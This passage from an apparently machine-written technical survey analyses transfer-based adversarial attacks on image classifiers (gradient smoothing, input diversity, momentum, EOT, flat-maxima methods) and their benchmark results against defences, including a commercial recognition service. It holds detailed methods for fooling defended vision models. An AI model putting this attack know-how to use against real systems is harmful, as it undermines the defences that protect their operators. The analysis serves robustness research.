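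Dong and colleagues began with heat maps of the image regions that matter most to a classifier's prediction. Three normally trained networks had similar heat maps, while four defended models relied on different regions. They attributed the difference to how the defences work: some train on a different distribution of images, and others transform each image before classifying it. An ordinary attack optimises its perturbation for a single image on the surrogate, so the perturbation is closely tied to the surrogate's regions and may have little effect on a model that uses other ones. They based this explanation on example images, and did not measure how much the regions differ or test whether the difference predicts which attacks fail.

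### An objective over shifted copies

Their remedy is to craft one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the image at once, so that it depends less on exactly where the surrogate's important regions lie. Let $T_{ij}(x)$ be the image $x$ moved by $i$ pixels along one axis and $j$ along the other. The attack solves

$$\max_{\lVert x^{adv}-x\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=-k}^{k}\sum_{j=-k}^{k} w_{ij}\, J\big(T_{ij}(x^{adv}), y\big),$$

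where $k$ is the largest shift and the weights $w_{ij}$ add up to 1. The sum has $(2k+1)^2$ terms, and each needs its own gradient. With $k=7$ there are 225 copies, so a ten-step attack would compute 2,250 gradients per image instead of ten.

### From many gradients to one

Dong and colleagues avoid this cost with an approximation. Write $g(u)$ for the gradient of the loss at an image $u$, an array with one entry per colour value. The gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients:

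$$\nabla_x \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, J(T_{ij}(x), y) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, \nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y).$$

Each term on the right follows from the chain rule. A shift moves colour values without altering them, so the value at position $(a,b)$ of the original appears at $(a+i,\, b+j)$ in the copy. Changing it affects the loss exactly as much as changing the copy at that position. To get the gradient for the original image, one therefore takes the gradient at the copy and shifts it back:

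$$\nabla_x J(T_{ij}(x), y) = T_{-i,-j}\big(g(T_{ij}(x))\big).$$

Everything so far is exact, as long as the shift fills the vacated edge with zeros, but it still takes one gradient per copy. The saving comes from the next step, which needs an assumption:

$$g(T_{ij}(x)) \approx g(x) \quad \text{for small shifts.}$$

If the gradient array is nearly the same at every copy, the attack can compute it once, at the unshifted image, and use it in every term:

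$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, T_{-i,-j}\big(g(x)\big) = W * g(x).$$

The left side sums shifted copies of a single array with fixed weights, which is a convolution. The kernel $W$ is a $(2k+1) \times (2k+1)$ grid of weights, with $W_{ij} = w_{-i,-j}$. Each entry of the result is a weighted average of the gradient's entries around that position, computed separately for each colour channel. Each step of the attack still needs one gradient, plus a smoothing operation that takes little compute.

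Dong and colleagues based the assumption on the common view that a convolutional network recognises an object wherever it appears in the image. They acknowledged that real networks have this property only approximately, and tested the assumption for small shifts. They shifted 1,000 photographs by up to 10 pixels in each direction, fed them to four normally trained networks, and averaged the loss over all photographs at each shift. The average loss varied smoothly and remained similar to its value for the unshifted photographs.

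However, this test measured the loss, and the assumption is about the gradient. The loss can be invariant to shifts without the gradient being invariant. If shifting an image never changed the loss, the objective would equal the ordinary loss $J(x,y)$, and its gradient would be the raw gradient, with no smoothing. The gradient array would then move with the image, whereas the assumption requires the array to stay in place while the image moves. Both can be true only if the gradient is already smooth, in which case the kernel changes it little.

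Averaging over photographs can also hide large changes in individual cases. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, found that a small shift can drastically change a network's prediction. Dong and colleagues also tested unaltered photographs, while the attack computes most of its gradients at images it has already perturbed, which seem to be more sensitive to shifts. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) describes a defence that randomly resizes and pads each image before classifying it. In one experiment, padding by a single pixel, which allows only four positions, was enough to weaken adversarial images.

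Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, gave the approximation a different basis. They assume that the gradient changes by at most $c_1$ times the distance between two images, and that the transformed copies lie on average within a distance $c_2$ of the original. The approximate gradient then differs from the exact average by at most $c_1 c_2$. If both have a norm of at least $c_3$, their directions satisfy

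$$\text{cosine similarity} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{(c_1 c_2)^2}{2c_3^2}.$$

When $c_1c_2$ is half of $c_3$, the similarity is at least 0.875, so the two arrays point in nearly the same direction. When $c_1c_2$ is twice $c_3$, the bound is −1, which any two arrays satisfy. This argument assumes smoothness instead of translation invariance. The gradient must change slowly as the image changes, and the shifted copy must resemble the original pixel by pixel. Neither condition is certain to hold for a classifier, and a generator's loss would have to be checked separately.

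### The kernel and its effect

Larger shifts should have smaller weights, because the adversarial image must above all fool the classifier when it is unshifted. Dong and colleagues compared three kernels, scaling each so that its weights add up to 1.

| Kernel | Weight at offset $(i,j)$ before scaling |
|---|---|
| Uniform | $1$ |
| Linear | $\big(1-\frac{\lvert i\rvert}{k+1}\big)\big(1-\frac{\lvert j\rvert}{k+1}\big)$ |
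| Gaussian | $\exp\!\big(-\frac{i^2+j^2}{2\sigma^2}\big)$, with $\sigma = k/\sqrt{3}$ |

A row of five pixels with gradient (4, −1, 4, −1, 4) illustrates what smoothing does. In one dimension with $k=1$, the linear kernel is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). The missing neighbours at the two ends count as zeros.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 4 | −1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| Direction of the raw step | + | − | + | − | + |
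| Smoothed gradient | 1.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Direction of the smoothed step | + | + | + | + | + |

The smoothed value at pixel 2, for instance, is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × (−1) + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5. The kernel removes fine alternation, so the attack brightens all five pixels instead of brightening and darkening alternate ones. It keeps changes that extend over several pixels. For example, smoothing (4, 4, 4, −4, −4, −4) gives (3, 4, 2, −2, −4, −3), which has the same signs.

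Smoothing makes each step less effective on the surrogate. In the five-pixel example, a small step of size $\alpha$ along the raw signs raises the loss by about $14\alpha$, the sum of the absolute gradient values. The smoothed step moves pixels 2 and 4 the wrong way and raises it by only $10\alpha$. When Inception v3 was both surrogate and target, smoothing with a small kernel lowered the success rate of Dong and colleagues' one-step attack from 79.6% to 75.4%. Ten steps were enough to compensate, and the momentum attack fooled its surrogate equally often with and without smoothing.

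The perturbation also becomes smoother, and more so with a larger kernel, but this does not make it harder to see. *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) reports that the method often leaves noticeable textures, especially in smooth parts of an image. Its proposed attack varies the kernel across the image to smooth most strongly in rough areas, where texture is less conspicuous.

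Dong and colleagues chose the kernel by testing adversarial images crafted on Inception v3. The uniform kernel was the weakest. The linear kernel worked best for the one-step attack, and the Gaussian did about as well or better when they added momentum or random transformations. They also tried Gaussian kernels from 1 to 21 pixels wide. The success rate against five defences rose with kernel width and levelled off beyond 15 pixels, so they used a 15 by 15 Gaussian kernel against all defences.

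### Input diversity

The best version of the attack combines smoothing with an earlier method called input diversity. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, started from the idea that iterative attacks overfit the surrogate. Training a network on randomly altered copies of its images reduces overfitting, so they randomly altered the image during the attack, using the alteration from the resize-and-pad defence.

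At each step, with probability $p$, the attack enlarges the 299-pixel image to a random size of up to 329 pixels and places it at a random position in a 330-pixel frame padded with zeros. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. It then backpropagates through any resizing and padding to get the gradient with respect to the pixels of the image before resizing. Xie and colleagues also tried rotating and flipping the image, but resizing and padding gave the best transfer.

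The comparison used 5,000 images and a perturbation budget of 15, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and Inception v4 as the target. The plain iterative attack succeeded on 14.8% of images. Adding input diversity raised this to 35.5%, adding momentum instead raised it to 36.6%, and adding both raised it to 63.9%. The combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains, so the two methods evidently do different things. But attacks made with a single ordinary surrogate still transferred poorly to defended models, and the combination fooled the defended Inception-ResNet v2 on only 7.0% of images.

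Diversity helped more with several surrogates. When Xie and colleagues held out that defended model and attacked six others, the success rate on the held-out model was 15.8% with momentum alone, 30.4% with diversity alone, and 39.4% with both. In these ensemble attacks, a higher probability $p$ improved transfer but reduced success on the surrogates.

Dong and colleagues call the attack with momentum and input diversity DIM, and the version with smoothing TI-DIM. If $D$ stands for the random resizing and padding, the first line of the momentum update becomes

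$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(D(x^{adv}_t), y)}{\lVert W * \nabla_x J(D(x^{adv}_t), y)\rVert_1},$$

and the second line, the sign step, stays the same. Leaving out $D$ gives TI-MI-FGSM, which has momentum and smoothing only.

Input diversity $D$ and the kernel $W$ both account for shifted images, as the random padding in $D$ moves the image by up to 31 pixels. Input diversity computes the true gradient at one randomly altered copy, so it doesn't need the kernel's assumption, but a single copy gives a noisy estimate. The kernel adds no noise but may introduce the same error at every step.

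### The experiment on eight defences

Dong and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 images from the 2017 competition, with a budget of 16, ten steps and $\mu=1$. DIM and TI-DIM altered the image with probability 0.7. The targets were eight defences:

- three networks that had gone through ensemble adversarial training
- the three best defences from the competition, namely a denoiser that Dong and Pang had helped to develop, the resize-and-pad defence, and the third-placed entry
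- two defences that transform the image before classification, one by JPEG compression and the other by total variance minimisation

With Inception v3 as the only surrogate, the success rates against five of these were as follows (in %).

| Defence | MI-FGSM | TI-MI-FGSM | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defended Inception-ResNet v2 | 9.5 | 25.8 | 13.0 | 37.4 |
| Denoiser | 6.9 | 25.7 | 9.7 | 38.3 |
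| Random resizing and padding | 8.7 | 23.9 | 13.3 | 36.8 |
| JPEG compression | 20.3 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 37.0 |
| Total variance minimisation | 19.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | 44.2 |

Smoothing the gradient raised the momentum attack's success rate against the defended Inception-ResNet v2 from 9.5% to 25.8%. Smoothing mattered more than momentum against these targets. FGSM with a smoothed gradient beat the ten-step momentum attack on all eight defences, even though it takes only one step and has no momentum.

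The next test attacked four normally trained networks together, fusing their logits as in the momentum paper. Smoothing again helped each type of attack on average. These are the success rates (in %) over all eight defences and for JPEG compression alone:

| Attack | Average, no smoothing | Average, with smoothing | JPEG, no smoothing | JPEG, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21 | 36 | 38.1 | 43.3 |
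| MI-FGSM | 46 | 73 | 67.7 | 77.2 |
| DIM | 62 | 82 | 82.5 | 83.4 |

TI-DIM's average of 82% is impressive because none of the surrogates was defended, unlike in the 2017 ensemble test of momentum. But the result is specific to its time and its large perturbation budget. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) used a budget of about 4 on the same scale and found that even advanced black-box attacks struggle against simple adversarially trained models.

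JPEG compression is the exception in the last row. Smoothing raised DIM's success against it by less than one point, compared with 32 points against the defended Inception-ResNet v2. DIM without smoothing already fooled the JPEG defence about as often as TI-DIM fooled the other seven, so smoothing had little room to improve it. Under an $L_2$ budget, smoothing reduced DIM's success against JPEG from 60.3% to 58.4%.

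The size of the gain also depends on the setting. It was smaller in the $L_2$ experiments, where Dong and colleagues allowed a root-mean-square change of 10 per colour value. Smoothing raised DIM's average success against the eight defences from 50% to 62%, a gain of 12 points instead of 20. For the one-step attack, the gain fell from 15 points to one.

The authors used a smaller kernel, 7 by 7, against ordinary classifiers, because these rely on image regions similar to those the surrogate uses. The benefit was smaller and less consistent than against defended classifiers. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, smoothing raised the momentum attack's success rate from 47.1% to 52.4% on Inception v4, and from 50.3% to 63.4% on the older network VGG-16. But with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, it reduced DIM's success rate on Inception v4 from 77.8% to 73.9%. An attacker who does not know whether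 the target has a defence cannot choose the kernel to suit it, and the experiment does not show how well a single kernel would work against both kinds of target.

### Optimising over random transformations

Researchers had already optimised adversarial images over many altered copies, for a different purpose. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, wanted images and objects that would still fool a classifier after a change of angle, distance or lighting. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), starts with a chosen distribution of transformations $t$ and maximises the average log-probability of a wrong label $y_{targ}$, minus a penalty for visible change:

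$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[\log P\big(y_{targ} \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'), t(x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $d$ measures the difference in colour between the altered and original images after the same transformation, and $\lambda$ is the weight on that difference. Because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, the attack estimates the gradient at each step by drawing some random transformations, computing the gradient through each, and averaging the results. The estimate approaches the true gradient with more draws, and the attack doesn't need to assume that the gradients are similar.

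Athalye and colleagues tested 1,000 images, each under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness and noise. On average, the classifier assigned the chosen wrong label in 96.4% of cases. They also printed a plastic turtle whose surface pattern made the classifier label it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Both tests were white-box, run on the same Inception v3 network they had used to craft the patterns. They noted that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation.

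EOT is also the standard attack on defences that rely on randomness. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used it to reduce the accuracy of the resize-and-pad defence to 0% at a budget of about 8. They had full access to the network and knew the distribution of the random changes, but not the particular draw. TI-DIM, without access to the defence, fooled it on 81.4% of images, using four surrogates and twice that budget.

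The translation-invariant attack can be seen as EOT restricted to shifts, with a convolution replacing the sampling. Input diversity applies one random transformation per step without averaging, a difference from EOT that Xie and colleagues pointed out. Momentum still provides some averaging, because the accumulated gradient combines gradients from different randomly transformed copies of the image.

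Xiang and colleagues extended the method to small rotations and changes of scale by converting the gradient to polar coordinates, where these changes become approximate shifts. In their tests, crafting 1,000 images took 566 seconds with their kernels and 56,580 seconds with EOT. Part of that hundredfold difference comes from the settings, since EOT took 50 steps with 50 samples each and the kernel attack took ten steps.

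The kernel attack also transferred better, fooling Inception v4 on 87.1% of transformed images compared with 51.4% for EOT. But it included momentum and input diversity as well, and momentum alone matched EOT on unrotated images (50.5% and 50.3%), so the comparison can't show whether a kernel is as good as true averaging. Dong and colleagues did not run the attack with all 225 shifted copies either. Smoothing helped against these defences in their experiments, but that could be because it imitates shifts or just because it removes fine detail from the perturbation.

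## Why the gains occur on classifiers, and how they held up in later tests

Momentum, like gradient smoothing, may improve transfer for several reasons, and the reason affects whether the gain extends to generators. A gain that comes from differences between classifiers may not carry over to a denoiser, but a gain that comes from making a larger change to the image might.

Researchers mostly proposed their explanations alongside new attacks and seldom tested one explanation against another. Much of the useful evidence comes from later studies that compared many attacks under the same settings. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (*Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, 2023) tested 23 attacks against 11 defences. Li, Guo and colleagues (*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, 2023) built TA-Bench, a benchmark of more than 30 methods. Zhang, Yao and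 Wang (*Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, 2024) studied how much the results depend on settings such as the number of steps. Wang and colleagues compared the momentum variants in their 2026 benchmark, TransferAttack, which also covers smoothing.

| Comparison | Photographs | Budget (0–255 scale) | Steps | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | 5,000 | 16 | 10 for momentum attacks, 50 for other iterative attacks | ResNet-50 in the main comparison |
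| Li and colleagues | 5,000 | 8 | 100 | Each of ten networks in turn |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10,000 | 16 | 10 by default, 1 to 20 in one test | VGG-16 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,000 | 16 | 10 | ResNet-50 |

### Momentum: steadier steps or a larger perturbation

In the momentum paper, Dong and colleagues measured the cosine similarity of successive perturbations, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over 1,000 images, the similarity was higher with momentum than without, which they took as evidence that momentum makes the steps steadier.

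The measurement confirms that the attack moves more consistently, but momentum would have this effect even if the gradients had nothing in common. Suppose all the normalised gradients have the same length and are perpendicular to each other. With $\mu = 1$, the accumulated gradients after $t$ and $t+1$ steps share $t$ terms, so their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{g_t \cdot g_{t+1}}{\lVert g_t\rVert_2\,\lVert g_{t+1}\rVert_2} = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t(t+1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{t}{t+1}} .$$

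The similarity is 0.71 for $t=1$ and 0.95 for $t=9$. Taking signs lowers it somewhat, but the updates are still far more similar to each other than the gradients are. High similarity therefore can't show that steadiness is what improves transfer.

Dong and colleagues used the shape of classifiers' decision regions to explain why momentum helps attacks transfer. Different classifiers learn similar boundaries around a photograph, but each also has small exceptional regions where it alone gives a wrong label. An attack that stops in one of these regions has found a poor local maximum of the surrogate's loss, and its image won't fool other classifiers. On this account, the plain attack easily gets trapped there, and momentum carries the image out. The account is plausible, but Dong and colleagues based it on pictures of such regions in earlier work and did not check whether their own images that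 failed to transfer lay in them.

They also briefly mentioned a simpler possible explanation, that steadier steps increase the $L_2$ norm of the perturbation, which may itself help transfer. An $L_\infty$ budget limits how far each colour value can change, but not how many values reach that limit. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, adversarial images had an average PSNR of 28.1 against their originals for the plain attack and 24.9 for the momentum attack. These correspond to root-mean-square changes of about 10.0 and 14.6 levels, where 16 is the maximum. Momentum thus made the perturbation about 45% larger within the same $L_\infty$ budget.

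An $L_2$ budget should remove this advantage, but Dong and colleagues found that momentum still helped under one. However, they divided the budget into $T$ steps of length $\epsilon/T$, so a perturbation used the whole budget only if every step pointed the same way. Ten mutually perpendicular steps would add up to a length of $\epsilon/\sqrt{10}$, or about 32% of the budget. The plain attack's steps varied more in direction, so it probably still made the smaller change.

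Li and colleagues avoided this problem by taking 100 steps of length 1 with an $L_2$ budget of 5, which lets any reasonable attack reach the limit. They measured how accurately the target models classified the attacked images, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Averaged over all surrogates and targets, accuracy was 92.31% for the plain attack and 92.34% with momentum. Under their $L_\infty$ budget, also with 100 steps, momentum reduced accuracy from 91.58% to 87.64%. Momentum helped only where it could enlarge the perturbation, which fits the size explanation well. However, the $L_2$ budget was also much smaller than the budget in the momentum paper, roughly 3 levels per colour value compared with 16.

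FGSM is another check because it uses the full budget without momentum. In the TransferAttack results of Wang and colleagues, the average success rate on three convolutional targets was 29.3% for the plain attack, 45.2% for FGSM and 49.6% for the momentum attack. On four vision transformers, the rates were 12.3%, 16.0% and 22.8%. FGSM achieved about three quarters of the momentum attack's gain over the plain attack on convolutional networks and about a third on transformers. But FGSM also fits the surrogate less closely, fooling it on only 49.2% of images, so this comparison doesn't isolate size either. A cleaner test would give the plain and momentum attacks the same $L_\infty$ budget and the same $L_2$ size.

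Perturbation size can't fully explain transfer. When Zhao and colleagues attacked shifted copies of the image without momentum, the PSNR was 27.9, almost the same as for the plain attack, but success on DenseNet-121 rose from 79.6% to 96.9%.

### Smoothing: shifted copies or low spatial frequency

In the translation-invariant paper, Dong and colleagues attributed the gains to weaker dependence on the image regions the surrogate uses. They also noted that the gradients of defended models follow the visible content of an image, whereas those of ordinary models look like noise. This suggests that the gains might come from smoothing an ordinary model's gradient, which could make it resemble a defended model's, rather than from anything to do with shifts.

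If the kernel works by imitating shifts, it should help in the same cases as real shifted copies. If it instead works by removing high spatial frequencies (patterns that alternate quickly across an image), it should help mostly against defences that filter out fine noise.

Two of the benchmarks allow a rough comparison. Zhao and colleagues found that their translation attack gave slightly different results when repeated. A kernel would have given the same result each time, so they evidently used randomly shifted copies, averaging five per step. Wang and colleagues describe the kernel version and add it to the momentum attack. The table gives success rates (in %) without and with each technique.

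| Target | Real shifts, added to the plain attack | Kernel, added to the momentum attack |
|---|---|---|
| VGG network | 72.7 → 96.1 | 57.9 → 57.9 |
| Inception v3 | 43.6 → 63.0 | 37.4 → 38.9 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 21.2 → 34.5 | 14.5 → 15.3 |
| Denoiser from the 2017 competition | 84.5 → 97.9 | 17.9 → 25.4 |
| DiffPure | 13.1 → 16.1 | 13.3 → 32.3 |

DiffPure is a defence that adds random noise to an image, then uses a diffusion model to remove both the noise and any fine perturbation. Actually shifting the image raised the attack's success a great deal on ordinary classifiers but helped little against DiffPure. The kernel more than doubled success against DiffPure but barely affected it on ordinary classifiers. Both methods helped against the older denoiser.

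The frequency explanation fits this pattern much better than the idea that the kernel is a substitute for shifting that takes less computation. Other results from Zhao and colleagues also support the frequency explanation. The CDA attack, which trains a network to produce smooth patterns, succeeded against DiffPure on 62.0% of images. It succeeded on only 3.9% against NRP, a purifier trained on smooth perturbations, while the plain attack, which produces finer noise, succeeded against NRP on 78.9%. In TransferAttack, the kernel likewise slightly reduced success against NRP, from 58.5% to 56.6%.

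The two columns do come from experiments with different numbers of steps, and the shifted-copy attack computed five gradients per step. But Li and colleagues also found real shifts more effective than the kernel, so they used them in TA-Bench. The original objective therefore seems sound, even though its fast approximation works differently. However, the objective's largest gains are on ordinary models, whereas Dong and colleagues designed it for defended ones.

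Zhao and colleagues tried to explain why some image alterations improve transfer more than others by measuring how much each one changed the logit of the predicted label. The average change was 0.23 for input diversity, 0.0017 for shifts and −0.035 for Admix, which blends in another image. Input diversity transferred best and Admix worst, so they concluded that greater input diversity improves transfer. The intermediate cases fit this conclusion less well, since adding random noise changed the logit less than rescaling pixel values did (0.000091 against 0.00039) but transferred better to all four undefended convolutional and transformer targets.

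### Overfitting and early gradients

Dong and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial image to training a model, with the surrogate models as the training data and transfer to another model as generalisation. If the comparison holds, more varied data should improve transfer and overly long training should reduce it. Their experiments and those of Xie and colleagues showed that extra surrogates and randomly altered copies of the image do improve transfer.

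Running the attacks for more steps also had mostly the expected effect. Zhang and colleagues ran seven attacks for 1 to 20 steps and found that the plain attack transferred less well with more steps. Momentum attacks improved at first. VMI-FGSM, which corrects each gradient using 20 random neighbours, kept improving through all 20 steps. Zhao and colleagues found that three momentum attacks peaked within ten steps and could then get worse, while attacks that use altered copies of the image took longer to converge. The altered copies seem to prevent overfitting, but momentum only delays it.

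Zhang and colleagues suggested more specifically that the decline occurs because gradients computed near the original image transfer better than later ones. Momentum with $\mu=1$ never discards those early gradients, which could explain its advantage. They tested the idea by making the first steps larger and the later ones smaller. With ten steps, the best such schedule recovered little of the gain from momentum. It raised the plain attack's average success from 36.1% to 38.4%, while momentum with equal steps reached 55.6%.

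A second modification worked better. It filled the accumulated gradient with gradients from random points around the original image before the attack began, which raised the momentum attack's success rate from 55.6% to 64.4%. Using gradients from a trial run of the attack instead raised it to only 60.7%. Both versions used equal preparation, five samples or five steps, so samples from varied nearby points were more useful than extra gradients along one path.

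### Flat maxima

Another explanation concerns the shape of the surrogate's loss around the final image. Suppose the loss has a narrow peak and a broad hill that is slightly lower. If another model's peaks lie a short distance away, an image on the surrogate's narrow peak may have a low loss on that model, while an image on the broad hill will probably still have a high one. An attacker who wants the image to transfer should therefore prefer the hill, even though the surrogate's loss is slightly lower there.

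One way to find such a place is the reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP). According to Wang and colleagues, it solves

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x^{adv} + n,\, y),$$

where the outer maximisation keeps $x^{adv}$ within its usual budget. At each step the attack first looks for the small change $n$ that best repairs the classifier's prediction, then computes its own gradient at that unfavourable point. An image scores well only if the loss remains high all around it.

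The gradient norm penalty (GNP) pursues nearly the same goal. For small $\epsilon_n$, a first-order approximation of the inner problem is

$$\min_{\lVert n\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon_n} J(x+n, y) \approx J(x,y) - \epsilon_n \lVert \nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert_1 ,$$

so resisting the worst small change means having both a high loss and a small gradient. GNP subtracts a multiple of the gradient's norm from the loss directly. To maximise the result, the attack needs the gradient of that norm, which depends on the matrix of second derivatives $H$. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $H$ has about 23 billion entries. The attack avoids computing it with a finite difference. If $u$ is the gradient divided by its $L_2$ norm and $r$ is a small distance, then

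$$\nabla_x \lVert \nabla_x J(x,y)\rVert_2 = Hu \approx \frac{\nabla_x J(x+ru, y) - \nabla_x J(x,y)}{r},$$

which takes one extra gradient.

Later attacks combine this idea with sampling. In TransferAttack, the average success rate across all 13 models, including the surrogate, was 38.3% for the momentum attack, 43.6% for GNP and 53.6% for RAP. PGN, which also uses a finite difference to seek flat maxima, reached 70.6%. MEF, which searches for the worst points by sampling the neighbourhood, reached 77.5%, the highest of the gradient-based attacks.

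These scores show that attacks designed to find flat maxima transfer well, but not that flatness is the cause. An attack named GRA, which averages gradients from the neighbourhood and has no explicit flatness term, reached 67.9%, close to PGN and far above GNP. The two ideas also overlap mathematically. If $r$ is random, with mean zero and independent entries of variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_r\big[J(x+r,y)\big] \approx J(x,y) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}(H),$$

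where $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the second derivatives along each colour value. At a sharp maximum this sum is strongly negative, so an attack that averages gradients over random neighbours already avoids sharp peaks.

The flatness explanation also has a logical gap, because a flat maximum protects against small changes to the image, whereas changing the model alters the loss surface itself. An image in a broad region of high loss on the surrogate can still have low loss on a very different target. Flatness should help most when the two surfaces are similar, but it can't guarantee transfer. The benchmark scores also don't show whether momentum or the kernel ends at flatter points than the plain attack.

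### Interaction between pixels, and a direct test

The last explanation looks inside the perturbation. Let $\Delta J(a)$ be the rise in loss when only pixel $a$ is perturbed, and $\Delta J(a,b)$ the rise when both $a$ and $b$ are. In its simplest form, their interaction is

$$I_{ab} = \Delta J(a,b) - \Delta J(a) - \Delta J(b).$$

If changing either of two pixels alone raises the loss by 1 and changing both raises it by 3, their interaction is +1. If changing both raises it by only 1.5, the interaction is −0.5. The effect of pixels with a large positive interaction depends on how the surrogate combines them, which may differ in another network. The Interaction-Reduced attack (IR) therefore adds a loss term that discourages interaction. Wang and colleagues summarise its rationale as the finding that negative interactions are associated with better transfer.

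Li and colleagues tested whether the interaction term explains IR's better transfer. IR also removes random patches of the perturbation and averages the gradients of many such copies, which could improve transfer without the term. They built a control attack with the same patch removal and the same number of gradient computations per step, but no interaction term. Averaged over surrogates, the control transferred better than IR under both $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ budgets.

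In a similar test of variance tuning, the correction used in VMI-FGSM, a control that averaged gradients over noisy copies again did better. These controls are the most direct tests of competing explanations in the four comparisons. In each case, the method's distinctive component was unnecessary, and random alteration and averaging accounted for the gain. None of these benchmarks included an equivalent control for RAP, GNP or the smoothing kernel.

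### Momentum in long and well-tuned runs

Most papers compare attacks at ten steps, a setting taken from the original momentum experiments, which favors the momentum attack over the plain one. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the plain attack succeeded 36.1% of the time on average with default settings, and the momentum attack 55.6%. With each attack at its best settings, the averages were 51.6% and 56.7%. Momentum's advantage fell from 19.5 points to 5.1, almost entirely because the plain attack improved. The plain attack's best setting was probably a run of very few steps, since its success fell as steps were added.

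Momentum still helped in long runs when both attacks took the same number of steps. The four-point improvement in TA-Bench under the $L_\infty$ budget came after 100 steps. But an attacker who can choose the number of steps has little reason to run the momentum attack that long. Zhao and colleagues found the same decline after about ten steps when the target was a vision transformer or PubDef, a model trained specifically to resist transferred attacks.

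In Zhao and colleagues' tests of targeted attacks, the success rates of the momentum attack and its Nesterov variant never exceeded 3% and fell in longer runs. A variant that looks ahead along only the previous gradient kept improving and reached 9.4%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a targeted attack needs a more accurate direction, which looking ahead may provide.

An attack's settings also affect its success on commercial systems. Zhang and colleagues crafted 100 images on VGG-16 with each of five attacks and submitted them to Google's image-recognition service. The average success rate was 23.6% with standard settings, and adjusting only the settings raised it by 11.6 percentage points. Many of the gains that papers report for new attacks are about this size.

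### Ordinary classifiers, transformers and adversarially trained models

TransferAttack tests every method on the same targets, so it shows where each gain holds. These are average success rates (in %) for each group of targets, excluding the surrogate. Every column after the first, except MEF, uses the momentum attack as its base.

| Targets | Plain attack | Momentum | Momentum and kernel | Momentum and input diversity | MEF |
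|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three convolutional networks | 29.3 | 49.6 | 47.9 | 64.8 | 93.6 |
| Four vision transformers | 12.3 | 22.8 | 18.5 | 40.5 | 81.6 |
| One adversarially trained model | 39.7 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 41.4 | 47.6 |

On average, the kernel slightly reduced the attack's success on undefended models. The largest drop was on the transformer Swin, from 28.1% to 19.0%. This fits the mixed results Dong and colleagues got on ordinary classifiers, even with a smaller kernel. Input diversity helped on both kinds of undefended model.

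Momentum also helped against transformers, and the relative gain was large, but success rates stayed low. Zhao and colleagues found a similar rise on ViT, from 21.2% to 31.4%, although the model already misclassified 5.3% of their unaltered photographs. Part of the difficulty comes from using a convolutional surrogate to attack a transformer. In TA-Bench, Li and colleagues combined several input alterations with momentum and an attack that favours gradients through a network's skip connections. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, this left four transformers with accuracies of 36.8% to 48.3%. With ViT-B as the surrogate, it left five convolutional networks with accuracies of 28.3% to 37.2%. An attacker who expects the target to be a transformer may therefore gain more by changing the surrogate than by changing the update rule.

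Adversarially trained models are a different case, because they would have misclassified many of the attacked images even without the attack. Zhao and colleagues report accuracy on unaltered photographs, so these errors can be separated from those the attack caused. Their first two models were trained on perturbations with an $L_\infty$ limit, and the third on perturbations with an $L_2$ limit. The table gives error rates (in %).

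| Adversarially trained model | Unaltered images | Plain attack | Momentum | Shifted copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 22.2 | 22.1 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| FD | 18.6 | 18.6 | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| AT2 ($L_2$ limit) | 23.0 | 61.2 | 64.9 | 62.3 |

The attacks had almost no effect on AT and FD, and momentum and shifts each added less than one percentage point to the error rate, even at a budget of 16. AT2 was much more vulnerable, but the plain attack caused most of the damage.

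Li and colleagues found the same with three newer robust models at a budget of 8. The models' average accuracy was 96.25% under the plain attack and 94.72% under the strongest combination of momentum and input alterations. Djilani and colleagues got a similar result in their RobustBlack experiments at half that budget. The translation-invariant attack had achieved its average success rate of 82% against defences much weaker than these robust models.

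Using a surrogate that had itself gone through adversarial training helped. With one such surrogate, Zhao and colleagues raised the error rate on AT to 62.0%, although the choice was favourable because the surrogate had trained with perturbations twice as large as those used for AT. In TA-Bench, robust surrogates also worked best against robust targets, but accuracy fell only to 86.37% when Li and colleagues combined them with the strongest attack loop.

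PubDef, by contrast, was vulnerable to both techniques. The plain attack succeeded on 48.7% of images, momentum on 60.8% and shifted copies on 78.4%. PubDef's developers tested it with a budget of 4, a quarter of the one Zhao and colleagues used, so these rates don't refute their claims.

### The place of the two methods today

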